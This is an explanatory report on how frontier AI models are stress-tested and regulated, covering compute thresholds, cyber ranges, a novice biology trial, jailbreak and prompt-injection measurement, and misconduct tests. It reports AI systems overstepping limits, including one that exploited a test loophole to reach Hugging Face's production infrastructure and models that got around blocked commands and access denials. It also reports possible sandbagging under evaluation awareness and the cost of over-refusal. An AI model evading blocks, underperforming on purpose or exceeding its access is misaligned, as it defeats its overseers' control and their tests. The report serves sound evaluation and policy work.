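# Stress-testing requirements for advanced AI models: what the tests involve and how jurisdictions differ

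## What a stress test of an AI model is, and what a law can require

A stress test of an artificial intelligence (AI) model puts the model under adverse or worst-case conditions to find its failures. The test can be run by the developer or by an external evaluator, a person or body outside the company that tests the model or checks the company's own tests. Governments focus mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which can write software, answer graduate-level science questions and carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. They worry that such a model might help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, or might do damage that nobody asked for. As of early December 2026, the European Union requires developers to test these models, California requires developers to publish how they test them, and the US federal government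 mostly tests them by agreement.

### Why nobody knows in advance what a model can do

Engineers decide what ordinary software will do and then check that it does it, but developers train frontier models on examples. The *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by over 100 experts, describes the process (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In the first stage, pre-training, a developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through a network of simple processing units, while an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units to reduce the network's mistakes. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the result, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones.

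No one building an AI model writes down a full list of the abilities it will have. The training objective may be only to predict the next word, and a model that gets better at writing code also becomes more useful to someone writing malicious code. Researchers cannot reliably identify a finished model's abilities by inspecting it, because what it has learned is spread over billions or trillions of numbers. Developers therefore have to test the model to find out what it can do. They also have to keep testing, because a model given a web browser, a memory and more computing time per answer may manage tasks that it failed without them. Getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools, extra computing time or further training, is called elicitation.

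### What testers try to find out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare the ordinary performance of models. A stress test is meant to find the worst a model can do, which makes a reassuring result hard to interpret. If testers fail to get a working cyberattack out of a model, the model may be unable to produce one, or the testers may not have tried hard enough.

High benchmark scores can also mislead. One interviewee in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said that if every model scores 95%, the companies may be training on the benchmark. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws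 for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

Testers of frontier models examine what a model can do, whether its safeguards hold, and how it behaves when it acts on its own. Tests of ability cover areas such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Where they can, testers measure uplift, which is how much better people do a dangerous task with the model than without it.

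Safeguards are the measures that keep people from misusing a model, such as trained refusals, filters on input and output, and account monitoring. Testers attack them by red-teaming, a deliberate attempt by people or programs to make a model or its safeguards fail. They look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Jailbreaks can be simple. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which harmful requests got past a model's safety training when researchers rephrased them in the past tense.

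To see how a model behaves on its own, testers set it up as an agent by connecting it to tools and giving it a goal, then watch the steps it takes. This is difficult because evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can change its behavior. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use.

A good answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. A model may have a dangerous ability even though its safeguards work well, and a model that oversteps its instructions can do harm without a malicious user.

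### Where the comparison with banks and medicines fails

In a bank stress test, a supervisor writes a scenario, such as a deep recession with a fall in house prices. The supervisor or the banks then work out each bank's losses under it, and the supervisor checks whether the bank's remaining capital exceeds a set minimum. AI testing has no such agreed scenario. One developer may test for cyberattacks using a skilled human operator and a week of computing time, while another uses a list of short puzzles, and both can truthfully report that they tested for cyberattacks.

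Stress tests of AI models resemble drug trials only in part. Uplift studies borrow the design of a drug trial, in which researchers fix the patients, the dose and the outcome in advance and compare treated patients with a control group. But a regulator judges a drug for a named use, weighing its benefit against its harm for those patients, and a general-purpose model has no single use for which to make that comparison.

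Stress tests of AI models have no agreed pass mark. In mature safety-critical industries, a system often has to meet a numerical threshold of reliability, but Bengio and colleagues note that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances about AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that argues for the means to pause AI development, attributes the difference to aviation having historical data and known ways of failing, while advanced AI systems are novel and change quickly. Developers therefore set their own standards in safety frameworks, which are written policies on which capabilities they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. The frameworks differ in the risks they cover, where they set thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one, so a model that "passes"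 has met its own developer's standard.

### From finished training to launch

After training, a model's first users are often the developer's own staff. This internal deployment matters because leading companies have models in-house that are more capable than those they offer to the public, and harm can arise at this stage. In the summer of 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful*, a system running on OpenAI's models found a security loophole during a test of its cyber capabilities and used it to get into the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A law that applies only from the day of release would not cover such a case. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every quarter under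 the current guidance, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

The developer's own tests overlap with this period and with training, because developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. A law can require these tests, specify what they must cover, or only require the company to describe them.

Outsiders then test the model, if the developer lets them or a law requires it to. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do much of this pre-deployment testing, which takes place before a model is released to users outside the company. By November 2026, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News. Private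 firms such as EquiStamp also test models. Some evaluators want to begin earlier, during training. A law can intervene in outside testing by giving a government access to the model or by requiring the developer to hire an independent evaluator.

After testing, the company decides whether to launch the model, hold it back, restrict it to chosen customers, or add safeguards first. In 2025, several developers added safeguards before launch when they could not rule out through testing that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In most places the company alone makes this decision, and a law changes that only if it gives a regulator or a court the power to block the launch. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters, blocking it works only before release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

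At or near launch, the developer publishes a system card, a report that typically describes the model's tests, their results and the safeguards. New York will require a transparency report by the time a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Legal duties can continue after deployment, and the most common is to report serious incidents by a deadline.

### Four things a law can do

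Governments have used these openings in four ways.

| Mechanism | What it means for the developer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to test | It must evaluate the model and reduce the risks it finds | The EU AI Act |
| A duty to publish how one tests and to be audited | It must disclose its methods and, under some laws, let an outsider check that it follows them | California's SB 53, for publication; Illinois adds audits from 2028 |
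| Testing by invitation | It may give a government access before release, and may decline | US Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 |
| A power to approve or halt a release | It cannot release the model, or must withdraw it from some or all users, if the government so decides | The US order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models |

The European duty applies to "models with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the Act lets developers run the evaluation themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's law, SB 53, as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving public bodies the means to verify the companies' claims. SB 53 does not itself require an outside audit. Illinois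 requires annual independent audits starting in 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary of the American rules.

Voluntary access lets a government learn about a model but not control it. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the federal order of 2 June 2026, which directs agencies to develop a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Ten days later, the government used export-control law to block non-US citizens' access to Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. A state can therefore have the power to stop a model even where there is no general duty to test models.

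### Whom the law covers: compute and revenue thresholds

A law that requires testing has to specify whom it covers before anyone runs the tests. Legislators have used training compute to do this, because a model's danger may not be known until it is tested. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is the amount above which a law applies.

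The total number of operations used to train a model is easy to confuse with a computer's speed, which engineers measure in operations per second. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, used both measures, setting thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters. A cluster running at exactly that speed would take a million seconds, about twelve days, to train a model to the 10^26 threshold.

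The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The California and New York laws apply above 10^26 FLOP and reserve their heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, gives three reasons why compute is a popular threshold: fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, developers can estimate it before building a model, and data centre operators may be able to confirm it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that the threshold burdens few companies, since only a handful can carry out frontier training runs, and then only once or twice a year. Adding a revenue threshold narrows the group further and spares small firms, but it can also exempt a well-funded laboratory that has no products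 to sell yet. Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would close this gap by also covering developers of very large models that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

Compute has become a worse proxy for danger over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that pace, the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds amounts to about twenty months of growth, and a fixed threshold covers more models every year, whether or not they are near the frontier. Better algorithms also deliver the same ability for less compute, as does distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. When Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier and stricter California bill in 2024, he objected that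 smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones it covered, or more so.

Developers have also moved much of their effort beyond pre-training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats pre-training compute as a good example of a proxy that has become unreliable, because reinforcement learning (training with rewards and penalties) and the computing power a model uses to answer have both grown in importance. New York's definition partly addresses this problem by counting reinforcement learning and other later training towards the 10^26 threshold. It does not count the computing power used to answer, so a model can become more capable by using more of it without coming closer to the threshold.

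Even the number of models above a threshold is uncertain. Using May 2026 estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The count of three is almost certainly too low, because it includes no Anthropic models, yet The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names Anthropic among the large frontier developers that must register with the state.

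Researchers disagree about whether to keep compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some defend them if governments execute them well, some would drop them, and others would keep them only in combination with measures closer to the risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also advises against using compute alone. The EU partly addresses this by letting its AI Office designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. But the developer still supplies the initial compute figure, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical mechanism in the existing rules for verifying it.

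## Testing what a model can do: cyberattacks, weapons and AI research

Testers use stand-ins, such as a simulated company network or a harmless virus, because they cannot let a model attack a real power grid. Arguments about the results are mostly about how closely the stand-in matches the real danger and how hard the testers tried to make the model succeed.

### From a threat to a test result

A test starts from a threat model, which describes who might use the AI model to do harm and which part of the work it would do for them. For cyberattacks, one threat model is a criminal who already has a foothold in a company's network and wants the AI model to carry out the rest of the attack alone. Another is a skilled hacking team that wants to work faster. Having the AI model work by itself is a good test of the first threat, but to assess the second, testers would have to compare skilled people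 working with and without it.

Testers then choose a task that represents the threat. In cybersecurity they often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) said these challenges were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and included little of the monitoring that real defenders do. UK AISI therefore began to build cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from end to end.

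After elicitation, testers score the result. A capture-the-flag challenge is easy to score because the model either produces the flag or does not, and testers can give credit for each step of a longer task. For written answers, developers increasingly use another AI model as the judge. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic cautioned in November 2026 that such a judge may rate an answer containing harmful information as safe because it also includes a warning. A model may also pass by a shortcut when the test environment exposes the answers.

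Finally, the developer compares the result with a threshold in its safety framework, which also sets out the consequence of crossing it, such as stronger safeguards or a restricted release. This takes judgement, because the results are usually numbers while the thresholds are described in words. If a model completes 22 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, it is not obvious whether it has crossed a threshold defined by words like "hardened" and "critical".

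### Why weak elicitation understates ability

If a model refuses to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), the test records a failure, just as it would if the model were unable to write one. Testers therefore try to get a version that does not refuse, or ask the developer to switch off the filters around the model. The test then measures what the model can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from it. Testers need to measure this because someone may find a jailbreak, or steal the model and train it not to refuse.

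Testers also give the model tools through a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands, read the results and choose its next step.

Computing time can matter just as much. Testers usually limit it with a budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of short cyber tasks with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task for each model. Under that cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks, which would take a human expert eight hours or more. It solved the sixth on every attempt once the testers removed the cap. UK AISI keeps the cap to compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do.

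An attacker can try again after a failure, so testers repeat the task. If a model succeeds in 10% of runs, and the runs are independent, ten runs have a 65% chance of at least one success.

Testers who examine only a general model may miss capabilities that further training can bring out. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its GPT-6 Astra model trained for authorised security research, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

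Testers cannot reliably tell when they have reached the limit of a model's abilities. More computing time may not help if the model detects that it is being tested and performs below its ability. A developer that wants to launch a model also has little reason to keep testing after a reassuring result. A legal duty to test therefore achieves little unless it also covers how much effort testers must make.

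### A simulated network attack: "The Last Ones"

UK AISI built "The Last Ones" to test whether a model could carry out a whole cyberattack without help. It simulates a corporate network with four subnets and about 20 machines, according to the news site The Decoder. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To do this, it must explore the network, steal login credentials, move from machine to machine and take apart unfamiliar software to learn how it works. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. UK AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it.

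The institute gives the model a computer running Kali Linux (an operating system that comes with security tools), a standard scaffold and up to 100 million tokens. Software condenses the earlier parts of a run so the model can continue when its working memory fills up.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its performance was still improving at the 100-million-token limit.

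UK AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, which completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts. This checkpoint also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and no model had completed it before. A test result therefore applies to one version of a model, and the version a developer releases may be stronger than the one outsiders tested.

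GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI had earlier reported 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, had the best result in a later comparison, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

"The Last Ones" is easier to attack than a well-run company's network because it has no active defenders and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The institute also warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the strongest models.

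### A harder network with no planted route

The institute spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, the institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two models had solved it.

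Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. In "The Last Ones", the designers planted a chain of weaknesses for the model to find. They planted no such chain in Zero Energy, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the network's security design. The testers told each model to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research division and gave it no further guidance. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

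In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut one run short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the testers had intended, though they still had no login credentials. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond to an attack, and the testers had switched off one set of Windows defences that did not work well in the simulation. The fictional company used no cloud services, unlike most real organisations. UK AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled.

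UK AISI noted that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could also improve the results, which it treats as a minimum. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own.

Progress this fast is a problem for anyone writing a test into law. A regulation that named "The Last Ones" as the required test in April 2026 would have been out of date by December, whereas UK AISI could replace its own test without changing any legislation.

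### A laboratory trial with novices

In biology, testers often worry more about what a model can help an untrained person do than about what it can do alone. Models do well on written biology tests, but someone trying to make a virus also has to keep cells alive, handle tiny volumes of liquid and notice when something has gone wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models helped novices with this practical work.

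Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked without guidance in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their tasks represented the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and used a virus that carries a gene for a fluorescent protein. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally filter dangerous requests. The people judging the samples did not know which group had produced them.

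The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Only nine people finished, too few for the main comparison to settle much. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI, but observed 6.6% and 5.2%. At those rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its results don't show that the models were useless.

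The researchers pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit, with a modest benefit most likely. This estimate uses more of the data than the main outcome does, but it is weaker evidence than a planned result because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data. Participants with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

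Part of the difficulty was getting useful answers from the models. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices may not have known enough to spot the mistakes. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial cannot show how much a 2026 model would help a novice. Participants did most of their work before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and both models and people's skill in using them have changed since. The researchers also did not ask participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

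The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave a more worrying account in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, saying that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them. That is compatible with a modest average benefit in Hong's trial, since a model can help with some procedures and fail at others. But neither finding shows how close a novice with a current model would come to making a weapon.

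A trial like this is also slow. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about six months after the laboratory work ended, and developers had released newer models by then. A law that required a full trial before every launch would either delay launches by months or lead companies to rely on results from an older model.

### Testing whether a model can do AI research

With AI research, the concern is that a developer could use a model to build its successor, and that successor to build the next, faster than anyone could test them. The users would be the developer's own employees, so refusals meant to stop outside criminals would do little to help.

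Much of the available evidence on whether models can do AI research is indirect. METR, a research non-profit, measures time horizons in software engineering, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. UK AISI calculates from METR's results that the horizon for 80% reliability has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. This is a reason for concern because software engineering is a large part of AI research, but a researcher also has to choose a promising question and recognise a bad result.

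Anthropic has tried to test some of that judgement with TASTE, a benchmark it introduced in August 2026 to measure how well models assess proposals for AI safety research. Kumari reported that the model Anthropic tested agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases. A high score would not show that a model could carry out a research project or speed up a laboratory's work.

### What ten runs can and cannot show

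Ten attempts are too few to measure a model's success rate precisely. A model that succeeds in 3 of them may have a true rate of 30%, but models with true rates of 7% or 65% would also sometimes get this result. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for each result, calculated with the standard exact method for repeated trials.

| Range | Model | Successful runs | 95% interval for the true success rate |
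|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

Even the rise from 3 to 6 successes for Mythos Preview could be luck. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. Counting completed steps helps, because recording that a run stopped at step 30 gives more information than recording only that it failed.

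A run of failures is harder to interpret. If a model's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers can rule out any rate that would make the observed run less than 5% likely. After ten straight failures, they can rule out only rates above about 26%, so the model might still succeed about one time in four.

To rule out a success rate of 1%, testers need 299 runs without a success, the smallest n for which 0.99^n is below 5%. If the model succeeds once, they need 473 runs in total. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 299 runs would cost about $50,000. A frontier developer could afford that for one test, but perhaps not for every combination of task, tools and model version.

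Even a 1% success rate may matter. An attacker who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent and failures do not alert the defender.

Suppose a law let a model pass if it failed a dangerous task ten times in a row. A model with a true success rate of 10% would pass about 35% of the time. If the developer could run the ten-attempt test three times and report only the best result, the model would pass about 72% of the time. A usable rule would have to fix the number of runs in advance and require the developer to report all of them. It would also have to specify the tools and computing budget, because a model that fails hundreds of times with a weak scaffold might still succeed with a strong one.

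UK AISI has released a tool called optstop that saves computing time by continuing tests where results are uncertain and stopping them where the estimate is precise or stable enough. Even with this tool, it takes hundreds of failures to show that a model almost never succeeds at a task, while one genuine success shows that it can do the task at least occasionally. Tests are therefore better suited to triggering precautions than to certifying that a model is safe.

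### A threshold at work: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity above its "High" level. A model reaches this level if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal.

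In August 2026, OpenAI said preliminary tests meant it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that this evidence and the Hugging Face incident had made it more urgent to strengthen its safeguards throughout training. The company had also paused the model for a time, according to *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Acting when an ability cannot be ruled out is sensible, because tests are much better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one.

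After further evaluations, OpenAI announced on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. It was the first model OpenAI had designated at that level, and the company released it two days later. The framework required stronger safeguards during development and before release, but did not forbid release.

Inside the company, the new restrictions included stricter isolation of the model and encryption of its checkpoints, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). For customers, OpenAI limited access to the most powerful cyber tools and added safeguards that can interrupt a task, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In ChatGPT, the user may have to review a flagged action. When another company's software uses the model through OpenAI's programming interface,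 the task stops. OpenAI warned that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI also rated Critical, has tighter limits. At its launch on 5 November, only selected customers with approval for security work could use it, and by default they had to connect from approved networks. OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to help develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. IBTimes Australia noted that independent verification of the company's claims was limited.

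UK AISI's December results give the rating some outside support. On Zero Energy, the Astra models found their own way through a hardened network when given only a goal, which resembles the second route to Critical. But the institute tested one simulated network with nobody defending it, while OpenAI's first route refers to many real systems. The threshold does not include a number for "many" or a minimum success rate for attacks. OpenAI wrote the threshold, decided that Astra had crossed it and chose the resulting restrictions. The released model still has the ability that led to the rating, so the public's protection depends on whether its safeguards work.

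## Testing whether safeguards hold and how a model behaves on its own

Developers combine trained refusals, filters and account monitoring because any one of them can fail. Refusals are part of the model itself, while filters and monitoring work outside it. Classifiers can stop an answer before the user sees it, and monitoring can reveal patterns that no single message would. These layers can work together. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

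A test result means little unless the testers report which safeguards were active. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the public version, so the results measure only how well the model's training makes it refuse. Tests of the complete product are closer to the conditions an attacker faces, but they can fail to show how much of the protection depends on one filter.

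For an open-weight model, the outer layers offer little protection, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data. UK AISI reported in October 2026 that this worked well on open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it.

### How testers measure the strength of safeguards

The simplest measure is the share of attacks that succeed, which depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. In a prompt injection attack, for example, a third party hides instructions in something the model will read while it works for a user, such as a web page. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%. If every attempt had the remaining 0.21% chance of success, independently of the others, an attacker would have about a 3% chance of succeeding at least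 once in 15 attempts and an even chance in 330.

Results also depend on the choice of attacks. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, tried a curated set of 1,810 prompt injections on Astra. The company estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra improved on its predecessor in both tests, but anyone who saw only the 99.79% figure would underestimate the risk from a persistent attacker.

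Testers also measure how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many harmful requests. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in December 2025 that the time UK AISI's red-teamers needed had risen roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The red-teamers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

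More recent results are similar. Digital Today reported that red-teamers found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards in about six hours, and that it worked on every malicious prompt they had prepared. Six hours of skilled work would deter a casual user, but not a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service. Once someone shares the method, other attackers can use it in almost no time.

Expert hours are also becoming a poorer measure of the effort an attack takes. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can search for jailbreaks, an attacker's computing budget matters more than the number of experts.

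### Known attacks and fresh attackers

When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer can train the model to refuse it or adjust a filter to catch it. Repeating the same attack shows only whether the fix works against that wording, and it may still fail when a new attacker words the same dangerous request differently.

Comparisons between models can also be skewed when the attacks were designed for only some of them. OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of prompts that other AI models had written to break earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than Astra, but OpenAI acknowledges that this is expected because the prompts targeted the older models. To check whether Astra's training carried over to new attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to generate training data.

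OpenAI also used attackers that could read Astra's answers and change their approach over several turns. It had kept these attackers out of training as well, and they differed considerably from the ones it trained against. When an attacker had n attempts, Astra passed only if it gave no harmful help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models, which is stronger evidence that its safeguards hold than a high score on known jailbreaks. But these attackers came from OpenAI's own red-teaming exercises, so they may miss the same weaknesses the company does.

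As with tests of ability, a good result applies only to the version tested, and outsiders may not be able to tell which version that was. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that companies often change a model's filters, instructions or weights without changing its public name. They examined 69,600 observations of six OpenAI model names over two months, using an identifier OpenAI supplies to indicate the system's configuration. None of the names referred to a stable enough system, including those OpenAI had tied to a fixed date. A regulator reading a test report may therefore not know whether the product on sale still has the safeguards the report describes.

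The public version of a model can also have stronger safeguards than the version tested. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and OpenAI said it had released the model with stricter safeguards against cyber misuse, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Someone would have to test the released version to confirm that.

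### The cost of refusing too much

Testers also count how often a model refuses requests it should have answered, because a model that refused every request would be impossible to jailbreak but useless. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones.

In some fields, the same question can be harmless or dangerous depending on who asks it. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about practical biology problems relevant to making a biological weapon. Astra scored 63% when refusals counted as wrong and 90% when they counted as right, so it declined to give a full answer about a quarter of the time. Those refusals might hinder an attacker, but they would also frustrate a biologist whose experiment had failed. Evaluators can't determine how many of the refusals were mistakes until they decide whom the model should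 help.

Anthropic criticised refusal rates as a measure in a paper dated 13 November 2026. Kumari gives the paper's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. Such a model might score well, but a person in distress may need an empathetic answer and directions to human support. Anthropic recommends testing for unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers.

Anthropic also argues that testers should examine whole conversations. In its example, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation suggests that the user wants to target vulnerable people. The company has one AI model play the user and respond to what the tested model says, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if it responds inappropriately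 at any point.

A multi-turn conversation is a much harder test than a list of single questions. A model that handled each turn correctly 99% of the time would get through 20 turns without a mistake only about 82% of the time, if its errors were independent. Anthropic warns that AI judges used for grading may favour longer answers or models from their own developer.

### How testers look for misconduct

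To find out whether a model will overstep its instructions, testers give it a legitimate task and put an obstacle or a temptation in its way. They then check whether the commands it ran stayed within the limits it was given, and whether its final report matches what it did.

In one of OpenAI's tests, a second model blocks a command that the tested model tries to run. The tested model can then stop, look for a safer way to do the task, or try to get around the block. In another test, OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking challenges and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that was off limits. A model could improve its score by attacking that system, which OpenAI calls a honeypot. The company developed this test after the Hugging Face incident and says it did not build any training exercises to target it.

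The table gives OpenAI's results for some of these tests, without the additional safeguards that protect its products.

| Situation | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model blocks a command | Retrying the command or getting around the block | 5% | 0% |
| The system denies access or gives a warning | Looking for another way past the barrier | 64% | 19% |
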